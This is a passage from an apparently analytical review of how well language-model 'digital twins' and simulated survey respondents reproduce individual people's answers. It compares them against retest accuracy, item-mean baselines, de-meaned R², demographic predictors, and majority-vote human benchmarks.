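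Some normalized scores make models look closer to people than the raw results do. For the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, Opus 5.5 with both sources has a raw correlation of 0.86, while the participants' own retest correlation is 0.95. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.91, but the reported normalized correlation is 1.00, which would put the model level with the participants. The reported figure is presumably higher because it averages a separate ratio for each person, and a participant with a very low retest correlation can produce a huge ratio.

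These correlations compare five trait scores within one person, so a model scores well if it reproduces common patterns, such as most people rating themselves more agreeable than neurotic. Park and colleagues also checked whether the model could tell participants apart, for instance who was more extraverted than whom. Here the interview simulation's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.56, compared with 0.86 when participants retook the test. In the economic games the correlation was 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the retest. The interviews had little bearing on the games, and the model found a basis for inferring someone's choice in only 5.5% of cases.

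Finally, the simulations are more consistent than the people they imitate, whose inconsistency is the reason for the retest standard. Opus 5.5 answered the survey twice for each of 200 participants, based on their interviews, and 96% of its answers were the same both times, compared with 80% for the participants themselves.

### Twin-2K-500

Interviews about people's lives are hard to anonymise, so outsiders can't freely use the transcripts. Toubia and colleagues wanted a dataset that anyone could use to build and check twins. In early 2025, they surveyed 2,509 Americans in four waves, and 2,058 completed all four. The participants spent almost two and a half hours on more than 500 questions and earned $37.

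The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. Participants also completed 16 classic experiments on human judgment and a pricing study in which they decided whether to buy each of 40 products. The fourth wave, two weeks after the start of the third, repeated the experiments and the pricing study, 88 questions in all. Participants saw the same version of each experiment as before, so differences in wording could not explain any change in their answers.

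To make a twin, Toubia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a participant's answers from the first three waves as text, leaving out the experiments and the pricing study. The twin then predicted the missing answers. They scored its predictions by how close they were to the participant's own answers on the answer scale, and scored the participants' fourth-wave answers in the same way.

Averaged over 17 tasks, the twins scored 71.7% and the participants scored 81.7% on retest, so the twins reached about 88% of retest accuracy. That is close to the interview agents' 85%, but the two are hard to compare because near misses earn partial credit. If someone picks 4 on a seven-point scale, a random guess scores 71% on average, because no answer is more than three steps away. Over all 17 tasks, random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of retest accuracy.

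Measuring progress from random guessing instead of from zero shows the difference:

$$\frac{71.7 - 59.2}{81.7 - 59.2} \approx 0.56$$

The twins' accuracy was a little over halfway between random guessing and the participants' own consistency. By the same calculation, GPT-4o with the interview scores 0.69 on the General Social Survey, and Opus 5.5 with both sources scores 0.85. Random guessing is a weak baseline, and Ahn and colleagues later found that the average human answer to each question predicts participants' answers in the twins' dataset better than the twins do.

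Toubia and colleagues tried a dozen set-ups, with different models, formats and instructions and some fine-tuning. All of them scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

Ten of the 11 experiments that compared groups of participants produced the known effect in people, and the twins fully reproduced six of those. Their failures often came from being too sensible or too well informed, and a twin that knows more than the person it represents is a poor copy even if its average score is good. One question described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5%. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. In another experiment, a high or low number swayed participants' estimates of how many African countries are in the United Nations, while 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54.

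### Results about groups

Companies often want to know which of several products people in general prefer, rather than what one customer would say. The claims for how well models predict these general preferences are even stronger than those for predicting one person's answers.

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025) used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. The surveys asked how likely people were to buy a product, on a scale from 1 to 5. Models that have to pick a number tend to choose the middle of the scale, so the researchers had the model play a consumer with a given demographic profile and answer in its own words. They then measured how similar the answer was in meaning to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and turned the similarities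 into a rating.

The method reached about 90% of human test–retest reliability, but despite the name, this measure is quite different from the retest in the interview study. Maier and colleagues compared average ratings across products, and they estimated the human standard by splitting respondents into random groups and checking how well the groups' averages agreed. If half the real customers loved a toothpaste and half hated it, the simulation could get the average right even if it assigned every rating to the wrong person.

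They also have an interest in the result, because they work for PyMC Labs, a statistical consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products and would save money if simulated customers could replace surveys. The result may still be right, but their interest is a reason to wait until someone else repeats the study on other products. A similar but weaker concern applies to the interview agents. Three of their creators, including Park, have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, but they designed the study and collected the data before that.

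*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that information about respondents can improve a model's predictions much more for the group than for individuals. Models predicted answers that members of a long-running panel of Dutch households gave from 2023 onwards. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of individual answers with no information about the respondent, and 53.1% with background facts, a profile and the respondent's most relevant earlier answers. The same information brought the overall distribution of predicted answers much closer to the real one, reducing the distance between them from 0.53 to 0.31.

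Even accurate predictions of a group's answers may require little knowledge of the group. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model's predicted distributions were off by 0.045 on held-out questions, meaning 4.5% of the answers would have to move to another option to match the real ones. Predictions that used the national figure instead were off by 0.056.

Experiments are a harder test for simulated groups, because the size of an effect matters as well as its direction. In 2024 Park and colleagues reported that their agents replicated the same four of five published experiments as the participants did, and that the agents' effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98 with the participants'. But the simulated effects were far too large, which a high correlation doesn't rule out. With Opus 5.5, the typical effect was about five times the real one. In one experiment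 the difference between the two conditions was 0.9 standard deviations among the participants and 4.7 among the interview simulations. Someone who used those simulations to decide how many people to recruit for a real experiment would recruit far too few.

### Simulated meetings that pass as real

Other researchers have tested whether readers can tell a model's words from a person's. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, collected Zoom recordings of an American school board, a New Zealand district council and a Washington appeals court. They identified each speaker from the highlighted video tile, then fine-tuned three open models on the transcripts and used them to simulate new meetings.

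Crowdworkers then read four-turn excerpts. Merrill and Srivastava describe the task in two ways. In the main text, raters saw a real and a simulated excerpt side by side and correctly chose the human one 45.5% of the time. In the appendix, raters labelled each excerpt as human or simulated, and identified 44.5% of the simulated ones. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so the simulated meetings passed the test in either version.

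Raters were right 60% of the time for GPT-OSS, 42% for Qwen and 36% for LLaMA. Merrill and Srivastava suspect that the GPT-OSS meetings were too polished. The LLaMA figure is odd because raters who can't see any difference should be right about half the time. If it isn't noise, raters noticed something about the LLaMA excerpts and took it as a sign of a human speaker.

Passing as human is still much easier than matching a particular person. In one simulation, a board member says, "Um, yeah, could we also do roll call?", which sounds real but might have been said by any member of any school board.

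Merrill and Srivastava trained one set of classifiers to judge whether a remark could plausibly come from a certain speaker, and another classifier to pick the speaker from everyone in the dataset. The fine-tuned models' remarks passed the plausibility test 51 to 61% of the time. The second classifier matched only 20 to 33% of them to the right speaker, although an appendix gives a higher average of 45%. With six to eight speakers in each dataset, guessing would be right about 12 to 17% of the time. The low match rate may be partly due to errors by the classifier, but according to the appendix, it recognised more than half of the real remarks for 13 of the 21 speakers, so the simulated speakers were harder to tell apart than most of the real ones.

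### How well people know each other

If people are poor at recognising or predicting a particular person, a model with a mediocre score may still be as good as a human. Two older studies show how badly people can do at this.

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without choosing the best ones. Readers then had to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

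The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to pick his answer over the model's 80% of the time, but the 25 experts who took part did so 51% of the time. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and the 98 ordinary research participants did little better than chance.

Unlike the civic meetings, this test was about one particular person, and many of the readers knew his work well. GPT-3 was also far weaker than the models of 2026. But the experts still did two and a half times better than chance, so the imitation was not perfect. Few people leave a lifetime of published argument for a model to learn from, so the result may not hold for someone whose record is a few dozen short posts.

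The other study is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). Its participants were 86,220 Facebook users who had taken a 100-question personality test. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict a person's test scores from the pages that person had liked. For some participants, a Facebook friend had also filled in a ten-question version about them.

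The computer's predictions correlated with people's own scores at 0.56 on average, and the friends' judgments at 0.49. Guessing would give a correlation of zero. The computer needed 10 Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse.

In *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, a report from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Park compares the interview agents to a good friend or therapist who can predict a person's answers. The Facebook study suggests that friends are worse at this than they might seem. But the 85% figure measures the agents against the participants' own second set of answers, so it doesn't show whether a friend would have done better or worse.

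The Facebook comparison also gave the computer an advantage, because it had learned from thousands of completed tests which Likes go with which scores, while each friend had only ten questions in which to describe someone. Both were estimating five broad traits, which is different from predicting what a person will say. A wife who misjudges her husband's score for openness may still know exactly how he will reply to a particular text message.

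## The case that the person's own answers are the right comparison

When nearly everyone gives the same answer to a question, a model, an annotator or a spouse can predict one person's answer without using any knowledge of that person. High accuracy and a tie with human guessers are therefore both weak evidence that a digital twin resembles the person it stands in for. Researchers who take this view argue that a twin should predict people's answers better than the item mean does, since the item mean is the same for everybody. They also argue that the twin should be compared with the target person's own repeated answers, which show how much about that person is stable enough to predict.

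Ahn and colleagues make this case in the most detail. They reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for human respondents, 52 of which tested the idea on data and supported it. Of those 52, 35 checked only averages and other group-level results, and 11 also checked how widely the answers spread. The other six, including the 2024 interview study by Park and colleagues and the Twin-2K-500 study, compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six reported how accurate the average answer would have been as a prediction.

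### Three people and three questions

A prediction can be accurate but impersonal. In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe rate their enjoyment of three activities from 0 to 10, then rate them again a month later.

| | Camping | Horror films | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, then 7 | 3, then 5 | 7, then 7 |
| Ben | 3, then 3 | 8, then 6 | 5, then 7 |
| Chloe | 3, then 5 | 1, then 1 | 9, then 7 |
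| Item mean, both times | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Predicting the item mean for all three people gives a total error of 20 points across the nine first ratings, or 2.2 points per rating. On a ten-point range, that is an accuracy of 78%. The second ratings differ from the first by 12 points in total, which gives a retest accuracy of 87%. So a prediction that gives Ana, Ben and Chloe the same ratings reaches 90% of retest accuracy.

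The item mean leaves out each person's *deviation*, which is their answer minus the mean. Ana's first rating of camping is 4 points above the mean, and Ben's is 2 points below it.

Only part of a deviation lasts. Ana rated camping 4 points above the mean the first time and 2 above it the second. If we take the average, 3, as her *stable signal*, the remaining point in her first rating is *noise*. Two ratings are too few to show what one person thinks, so instead of splitting individual answers, Ahn and colleagues fit a statistical model to thousands of repeated answers and estimate how much of the variation is stable.

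The stable signal has two parts. The *person signal* is someone's average stable deviation over all the questions. Ana's stable deviations are 3, 0 and 0, so her person signal is +1, which means that she tends to give slightly higher ratings than the others. The *person-by-item signal* is what remains for each question after subtracting that tendency:

| | Person signal | Camping | Horror films | Cooking |
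|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | 0 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| Chloe | −1 | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Ben's first rating of horror films is 8, the sum of the item mean (4), his person signal (0), his person-by-item signal (3) and noise (1). His general tendency is average, but he likes horror films much more than the others do, and camping less. A twin of Ben that misses these differences is of little use.

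### A score that ignores the average

Ahn and colleagues measure knowledge of individuals with *de-meaned R²*. They subtract each question's human mean from both the real answers and the predictions, correlate the two sets of deviations over all people and questions, and square the result:

$$R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \operatorname{Corr}\left(\text{answer} - \text{item mean},\ \text{prediction} - \text{item mean}\right)^2$$

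The score is 0 if the predictions don't follow people's departures from the average at all, and 1 if they follow them perfectly, although the predicted departures could still all be too small or too large.

A model might predict 6, 4 and 6 for Ana, 6, 4 and 7 for Ben, and 4, 4 and 7 for Chloe. Its errors on the first ratings also total 20 points, so its accuracy is 78%, the same as for the item mean. It correctly places Ana above the average for camping and Chloe below it, but it gets Ben's view of camping wrong and misses his taste for horror films. Its de-meaned R² is 0.07, about what real models score.

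### The average answer beats the model

Ahn and colleagues applied both measures to four public datasets:

- Twin-2K-500, with twins that GPT-4.1-mini simulated from long survey records.
- The Megastudy, a set of new studies that Peng and colleagues ran with people from the same pool, simulated by GPT-4.1.
- ANES, an American election survey, with predictions that Argyle and colleagues had obtained from GPT-3.
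- SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on 170 of them and kept 40 for testing.

The baseline predicts each person's answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same question, excluding the person's own answer.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
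| Megastudy | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

Accuracy is out of 100. The datasets use different scoring rules, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

The baseline does better in all four. On Twin-2K-500, the twins reached 89.0% of the human retest accuracy of 81.63, a figure that supporters of digital twins like to quote. The baseline result changes what that figure means, because the item mean reached 92.6% of retest accuracy with no information about the person.

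The margins are narrow, between 1.1 and 2.9 points, and losing to the average doesn't prove that a model has no information about individuals. A model could accurately predict how Ana differs from other people and still lose because its estimate of how much people in general like camping is wrong. The models did make errors of this kind. In Twin-2K-500, the twins' average answer to a question was off by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale.

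De-meaned R² is therefore the more informative result. Errors about the average still affect it, but correcting for them in the Megastudy raises it only from 4.44% to 5.70%.

The models' predictions do capture some information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues reassigned each Megastudy participant's predictions to another participant in the same study, and repeated this 10,000 times. De-meaned R² never rose above 0.036%, so chance can't explain the original 4.44%. In ANES, most of what GPT-3 got right about individuals was political. R² for single questions was 21% for ideology and 19% for party identification, but only 0.05% for patriotism.

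A model can raise its correlation with one person's answers to many questions by reproducing common patterns, as with the personality scores in the study by Park and colleagues. In the Megastudy, the model's predictions correlated with a participant's answers at 0.35 on average, while the mean answers to each question correlated with them at 0.42.

### How much there was to find

A de-meaned R² of 5% would be respectable if people's deviations were mostly random. The argument that models are already close to people relies partly on human inconsistency. Twin-2K-500 provides a measure of that inconsistency because its participants answered 49 of the relevant questions twice, typically about four weeks apart.

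Stable signal made up 61.2% of the variation in deviations, and noise made up the other 38.8%. Someone who knew every participant's stable views exactly would therefore score a de-meaned R² of 61.2%, which Ahn and colleagues call the test–retest ceiling. The twins scored 5.28%, about 9% of that ceiling.

A participant's own earlier answers also fall short of the ceiling, because they contain noise of their own. The two sets of deviations correlate at 0.612, so earlier answers would score about 0.612², or 37%. This is a fairer target for a twin than perfection, and it is still seven times the twins' score.

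Most of the stable signal concerned particular questions. The person-by-item signal accounted for 54.8 percentage points of the variation and the person signal for 6.4, a ratio of about 8.5 to 1. The twins were much better at the smaller part:

| Share of the signal recovered | Person signal | Person-by-item signal |
|---|---|---|
| The twin | 32% | 10% |
| The person's own earlier answers | 88% | 58% |

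The twins reproduced some of each person's general tendency to answer high or low, but little of what that person thought about one thing compared with another.

The ceiling may be somewhat too high. A participant who remembers choosing 5 a month ago may choose 5 again to be consistent, and the calculation would count that as a stable view. The Megastudy asked each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that its answers were as stable as those in Twin-2K-500. On that assumption, the model recovered 9% of the person-by-item signal in the Megastudy.

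The twins also did much better on some questions than on others. On ten questions about the participants' own support for government policies, the person-by-item signal made up 55.7% of the variation, and the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of it. On 29 questions outside the policy task, most of them from experiments on judgment, the signal was almost as large (49.7%), but the twins recovered only 0.4 points. The participants' earlier answers to those 29 questions recovered 25.6 points.

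A twin might therefore be useful for predicting a person's view of a tax but nearly useless for predicting their response to a bet. Political views tend to be correlated, so a record that contains some of them helps predict the rest. It is less clear which survey answers would reveal a tendency to take a particular kind of bet.

### Richer records and other models

If a twin misses what is particular to a person, the obvious remedy is to tell it more about that person. The Megastudy tested this with up to about 2,100 tokens of information per participant. With GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, the setting that minimises randomness in a model's output, de-meaned R² rose as follows:

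| Information about the person | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| Demographic facts | 2.19% |
| Summary of psychological measures | 2.50% |
| Full survey record | 4.44% |

Using the full record doubled the score obtained from demographic facts, so the extra information helped. But more than 90% of the differences between people remained unexplained.

Switching to another model made little difference. With the full record and each model at its default temperature, GPT-4.1 scored 3.05%, DeepSeek 3.44%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.14%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.81% and GPT-5 2.19%. GPT-5 did worst, although it was a stronger model than GPT-4.1 in most respects. In Twin-2K-500, the score stayed between 3.87% and 6.21% across changes to the model, the prompt and the output format.

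All of these models were well behind the best ones by late 2026, and none of the four datasets includes the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues collected. Their simulations were about nine points more accurate when based on interviews than when based on demographic facts. The item mean can't explain that gain, because it is the same for everybody. The results of Ahn and colleagues therefore show that a digital twin can get an impressive-looking score by only reproducing the average answer, but not that every twin does this.

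Ahn and colleagues also tested whether the survey records contained useful information that the models had not used. They used *ridge regression*, a simple statistical method that predicts an outcome from many variables and keeps each variable's influence small to avoid fitting chance patterns. For each question, they fitted the regression to some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict the deviations of other participants.

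The regression scored 9.00% in the Megastudy and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' scores. It had an advantage because it was trained on other participants' real answers to each question, while the models were given none. But its scores show that the records held usable information that the models missed. Since even the regression scored far below the 61.2% ceiling, much of what distinguished these people may not have been in their records.

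### Fine-tuning

Training a model on human answers might teach it how people differ. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers, and Toubia and colleagues had lightly fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 participants. Ahn and colleagues compared each with the untuned model:

| | Megastudy, before and after | Twin-2K-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions, as a share of the human spread | 63%, 93% | 58%, 72% |
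| Correlation between the model's and people's item means | 0.77, 0.59 | 0.70, 0.29 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in percentage points | 4.31, 1.71 | 5.67, 0.52 |

Before fine-tuning, the predictions were too similar to one another, a common fault in simulated respondents. Fine-tuning largely fixed this in the Megastudy, but the models predicted the additional high and low answers for the wrong people. They also became worse at predicting the average. A researcher who checked only the spread of the predictions would have judged the fine-tuning a success.

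These are only two fine-tuned models, and Toubia and colleagues did not report which participants they trained on or what objective they used. SocSci210 gives a better test of whether such training carries over to new questions, because Kolluri and colleagues kept 40 whole studies out of the training data. When they trained a version of their model directly on human answers, its score was 7.57% for the training studies but only 0.73% for the other 40. A second version, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, scored 3.65% and 1.83%. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, scored 1.77% on the held-out studies. So fine-tuning helped the models on studies they had already seen but gave them almost no advantage on new ones.

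### Models against simple demographic predictors

The item mean uses no information about the target person. Another baseline uses a few demographic facts, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether models could beat one of this kind. The study used ten attitude questions from the General Social Survey in the United States and 16 from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models received a short demographic profile of a person and predicted that person's answer.

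The researchers built four predictors without a language model, using half of the human respondents, and tested everything on people from the other half:

- The most common answer to the question.
- A lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics. If fewer than 20 people match, it uses a broader group.
- A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each answer from the demographic facts.
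- A random forest, which combines the predictions of 300 decision trees.

On the American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model tied with it, and the logistic regression beat both with 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table was right about 39% of the time, and the language models between 17% and 28%.

Part of that second gap comes from the scoring. Many of the World Values questions use ten-point scales, and a prediction of 7 counts as wrong when the person chose 8. When Chen and colleagues measured distance instead, the language models were off by 1.83 to 2.05 scale points on average and the lookup table by 1.74. The table was still more accurate, but the best model came fairly close.

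A model that has only demographic facts can't distinguish between two people with the same profile, and neither can a lookup table. So this study tests whether models can infer what demographic facts imply about people's opinions, which is more basic than the Megastudy's test of how well models use a detailed record. The models' inferences are roughly right, but they exaggerate what those facts imply.

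Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. On a World Values question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the share who leaned towards individual responsibility differed by less than 5 points between education levels among real respondents, but by 74 points in Sonnet's answers.

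This error is nearly the opposite of predicting the item mean for everyone. The simulated people differ from one another as representatives of their groups, so the simulation gives wrong answers for anyone who is untypical of their group. A larger model didn't solve the problem, since Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku.

The exaggeration would also mislead a company that cared only about groups. Chen and colleagues checked which group held an attitude most strongly, as a marketing team might when choosing whom to target. Sonnet's single-answer predictions picked the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

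### When nobody has answered the question yet

The strongest objection to these baselines is that they need the data that a simulation is supposed to replace. A researcher can calculate an item mean only after asking people the question, and by then doesn't need a simulation to find the average.

Jia and colleagues left majority answers out of their study of Dutch households because, they argue, majority answers taken from the held-out data would be "oracle references rather than usable baselines in the intended setting." An oracle uses information that nobody would have in practice. Their baseline was instead the same language model without any information about the respondent, which matched about five percentage points fewer answers than the model with the richest record.

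That comparison shows that the record helps, but not why. The model without a record was given only the question and the possible answers. Background facts about a respondent could improve a model's guesses partly by indicating what population the respondent comes from, and so what the average answer is likely to be. Comparing the simulation with real people's average answers would separate this benefit from the benefit of knowing about the individual.

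Whether the objection holds depends on what the baseline is for. In a validation study, researchers must already have real answers to score the model. They can calculate the item mean from those answers without collecting more data, so it doesn't matter that they couldn't do this for a new question. Ahn and colleagues reply to Jia and colleagues along these lines. Retest accuracy is no more available in practice than the item mean, since it requires the target person's own answer, but nobody objects to using it as a yardstick.

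The objection is much stronger as a point about usefulness. A company that wants to know what people will think of an unannounced product has no item mean, and may not want to reveal the product to get one. A model that predicts average answers reasonably well is then worth having, even if it can't tell one customer from another. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's average answers had a correlation of 0.77 with people's average answers over 133 questions. GPT-4.1 hadn't seen any human answers to those questions, whereas the item-mean baseline can't make a prediction without them.

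Still, an approximate item mean is often cheap. If answers to a question have a variance of σ², the expected squared error of predicting one person's answer from the average of *n* other people is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With 20 random respondents, the error is only 5% larger than with a perfectly known average. Fewer might be enough to match a language model. In Twin-2K-500, individual answers had a standard deviation of about 26 points around the item mean. By a rough calculation, the average of four random respondents would typically miss the true average by 0.8 × 26/√4, or about 10 points, which is slightly better than the twins' 11.5. Four random members of the right population can be hard to find, especially if the population is small or secretive. But simulating more people wouldn't help the model in the same way, because its errors about the average don't cancel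 out.

The results of Jia and colleagues also fit the idea that models rely heavily on common answers. Their simulations were least accurate on divisive questions and for people with unusual views, which is where an item mean would also do worst. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Megastudy, where the size of the model's errors on each question correlated at 0.71 with the size of the item mean's errors. Jia and colleagues advise the most caution when using simulations to predict individuals.

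### When low error is enough

Researchers don't need to know about individuals for many purposes, such as finding the average rating of a new toothpaste. Ahn and colleagues accept this, and distinguish between studies that need the right averages, studies that also need the right spread of answers, and studies that need each person's answer. They ask only that researchers test for what they intend to claim.

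Digital twins can reproduce an average effect without predicting how individuals answer. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a framing experiment, which tests whether the wording of a choice affects what people choose, with the participants and twins of Twin-2K-500. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But among people who had seen the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, so the twins' answers gave almost no indication of who was more inclined to which answer.

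But a researcher can't count on the averages being right. In the same 12 experiments, anchoring, where an irrelevant number sways people's estimates, had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations in the twins and 0.93 in the humans. In the sunk-cost experiment, which concerns money people have already spent, the twins' effect went in the opposite direction from the human one.

A simulation that matches the average answer to a survey question can help someone who needs only the average, but it can still hide how much people disagree. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes one question that 30 people answered with an average of 2.07. Eight of them chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4. One of the models simulated respondents repeatedly and answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts, for an average of 1.99. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) recommends synthetic respondents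 for tasks such as testing questionnaire wording or comparing broad segments of a population, but warns against treating good group-level results as proof that a simulation can replace a particular person.

Even a researcher who wants only an average sometimes needs twins that predict individuals' answers. Many researchers hope to combine twins with a smaller number of real participants. They would question some people, measure how far those people's twins were off, and use that error to correct the twins' average for everyone else. This correction, called *prediction-powered inference*, removes the twins' overall bias. But it makes the estimate more precise than the real answers alone only if the twins' answers predict who will answer above or below the average.

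If the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is ρ, the variance of the estimate can fall by at most a fraction ρ², even with unlimited twins. For an experiment with two conditions, ρ is the correlation among people in the same condition. In the 12 experiments that Wang and colleagues examined, the median correlation was 0.028, which allows a reduction of less than 0.1%. The highest was 0.26, which allows 6.7%.

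The twins would need a ρ² of more than 0.1, or a correlation of at least 0.32, to replace even a tenth of the planned participants. None of the 12 experiments reached that correlation. Wang and colleagues then tried a study of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where a person's party should help predict their answers. Of the six models they used, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.22. The largest reduction in variance was 6.9%, even with a correction estimated from the full human sample.

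## What a majority vote of annotators measures

In TwinVoice, the three annotators picked the real reply 64% of the time on average, and their majority vote picked it 66% of the time, a gain of one item out of 50. A majority vote can improve accuracy much more when annotators make different mistakes, so the small gain suggests that these three often made the same ones. This affects how we should interpret the 66% when comparing it with a model's score of 60%.

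### How a vote became "human performance"

Researchers were reporting majority votes as human scores before anyone tested persona simulation this way. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowdworkers to take GLUE, a set of nine tests of English understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The workers practised on 20 examples per task, five of them labelled each test item, and the majority answer counted as the human one. Ties, which occurred on about 2% of items in one task, went to the label that was more common in the development data. The human score was 87.1, and the best model scored 83.9.

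Nangia and Bowman called their figure conservative because the workers were not experts and had little training. In an earlier study, the majority vote of five linguistics PhD students scored about five points higher on the grammar task. But the comparison also favored people, since it compared a panel of five with a single model.

By July 2019 a model had reached 88.4. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with a harder set of tasks in *SuperGLUE*. Where no human score existed, they again took the majority vote of five workers, usually on 100 items per task. Humans scored an estimated 89.8, and their best model scored 71.5. They had left out several candidate tasks on which an existing model matched or beat the workers, so some of the human lead came from the choice of tasks.

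TwinVoice does the same with three annotators. It also reports their average individual score and how often they agreed, so readers can check what the vote added.

### Condorcet's result

The usual argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, each voter is right with a probability *p* above one half, and their errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows.

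For three voters, the chance that at least two are right is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three voters are each right with probability *p* = 0.64, independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is 0.262 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.442, so their majority vote would be right about 70.5% of the time. The majority of five such voters would be right 75% of the time, and the majority of eleven would be right 83% of the time.

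The condition is easier to meet with four options, because in a large group the right option wins as long as each voter chooses it more often than any single wrong one, even if they choose it less than half the time.

Independent votes are harder to get. If three annotators always make the same choice, their majority vote is exactly as accurate as one annotator's choice. If most readers of an item prefer the same wrong answer, adding readers makes a wrong majority more likely.

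### The sum for TwinVoice

Suppose each TwinVoice annotator is right 64% of the time, their errors are independent, and their wrong choices are spread evenly over the three distractors. At least two of the three annotators would then pick the real reply on 70.5% of items. On about another 17%, each would pick a different reply, and one of them would be right. Breaking those ties at random would raise the vote's accuracy to about 76%.

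The observed 66% is lower than either figure, but the shortfall is only two to five items out of 50, which could be chance. The agreement between annotators is much stronger evidence that their errors were not independent.

Going by the kappa of 0.690 that Du and colleagues report, two annotators chose the same reply on about 77% of items. With independent errors, both would be right on 0.64² of the items, and both would choose a given distractor on 0.12²:

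$$0.64^2 + 3 \times 0.12^2 \approx 0.45$$

Independent annotators would have agreed on 45% of items, but these annotators agreed on 77%. They also agreed with each other more often than with the target person, whose reply they identified 64% of the time.

Two annotators can agree because both are right or because both chose the same wrong reply. Averaged over the three pairs, both annotators can be right on at most 64% of items, so at least 13 percentage points of their agreement must come from shared errors. For a typical pair, that is six or more items out of 50, compared with about two if they made errors independently.

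The table compares what independence predicts for 50 items with an invented pattern that fits the reported figures.

| Annotators' choices | Items if errors were independent | Items in a pattern that fits |
|---|---|---|
| All three choose the real reply | 13.1 | 23 |
| Two choose the real reply | 22.1 | 10 |
| One chooses the real reply, two the same distractor | 4.1 | 6 |
| Three different replies, one of them real | 8.3 | 1 |
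| Nobody chooses the real reply | 2.3 | 10 |

In the invented pattern, all three annotators choose the same distractor on each of the last ten items, and the one tie counts as wrong. Individual accuracy averages 64%, the vote is right on 33 items, and kappa is 0.69. The vote gains so little over the average annotator because it corrects one annotator's error on ten items but loses one annotator's correct answer on seven others.

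Other patterns also fit the three figures, but every one that fits includes at least nine items on which no annotator identified the real reply, however ties are settled.

The 70.5% assumes that the annotators were equally accurate. They may not have been, but moderate differences would hardly change the figure, and the 13% minimum for shared errors doesn't depend on this assumption. The 77% assumes that chance agreement was 25%. Chance agreement may have been slightly higher, in which case a kappa of 0.69 would mean that raw agreement was higher too.

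Differences in difficulty between items are a more serious complication, because they make annotators agree even without a shared misreading. Suppose the annotators knew the answer to 26 items and guessed at random on the other 24. They would average 32 right, or 64%, and a pair would also agree on 64% of items. A majority vote would be no more accurate than a single annotator, because it would still be a random guess on those 24 items. Differences in difficulty alone could therefore explain why voting doesn't improve accuracy.

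However, it can't explain 77% agreement. If annotators do no worse than chance on the hard items and spread their wrong choices evenly, an accuracy of 64% allows at most 64% agreement. Something in the hard items must have drawn them towards the same wrong answers.

### The most typical reply

Du and colleagues asked annotators which reply the user would most likely write, and told them to consider its style, tone and vocabulary and whether it made sense with the post and the history. For difficult items, they told annotators to choose the relatively best option. These instructions are a sensible way to predict what someone would write, but they suggest that the majority vote identifies the reply that looks most typical of that person.

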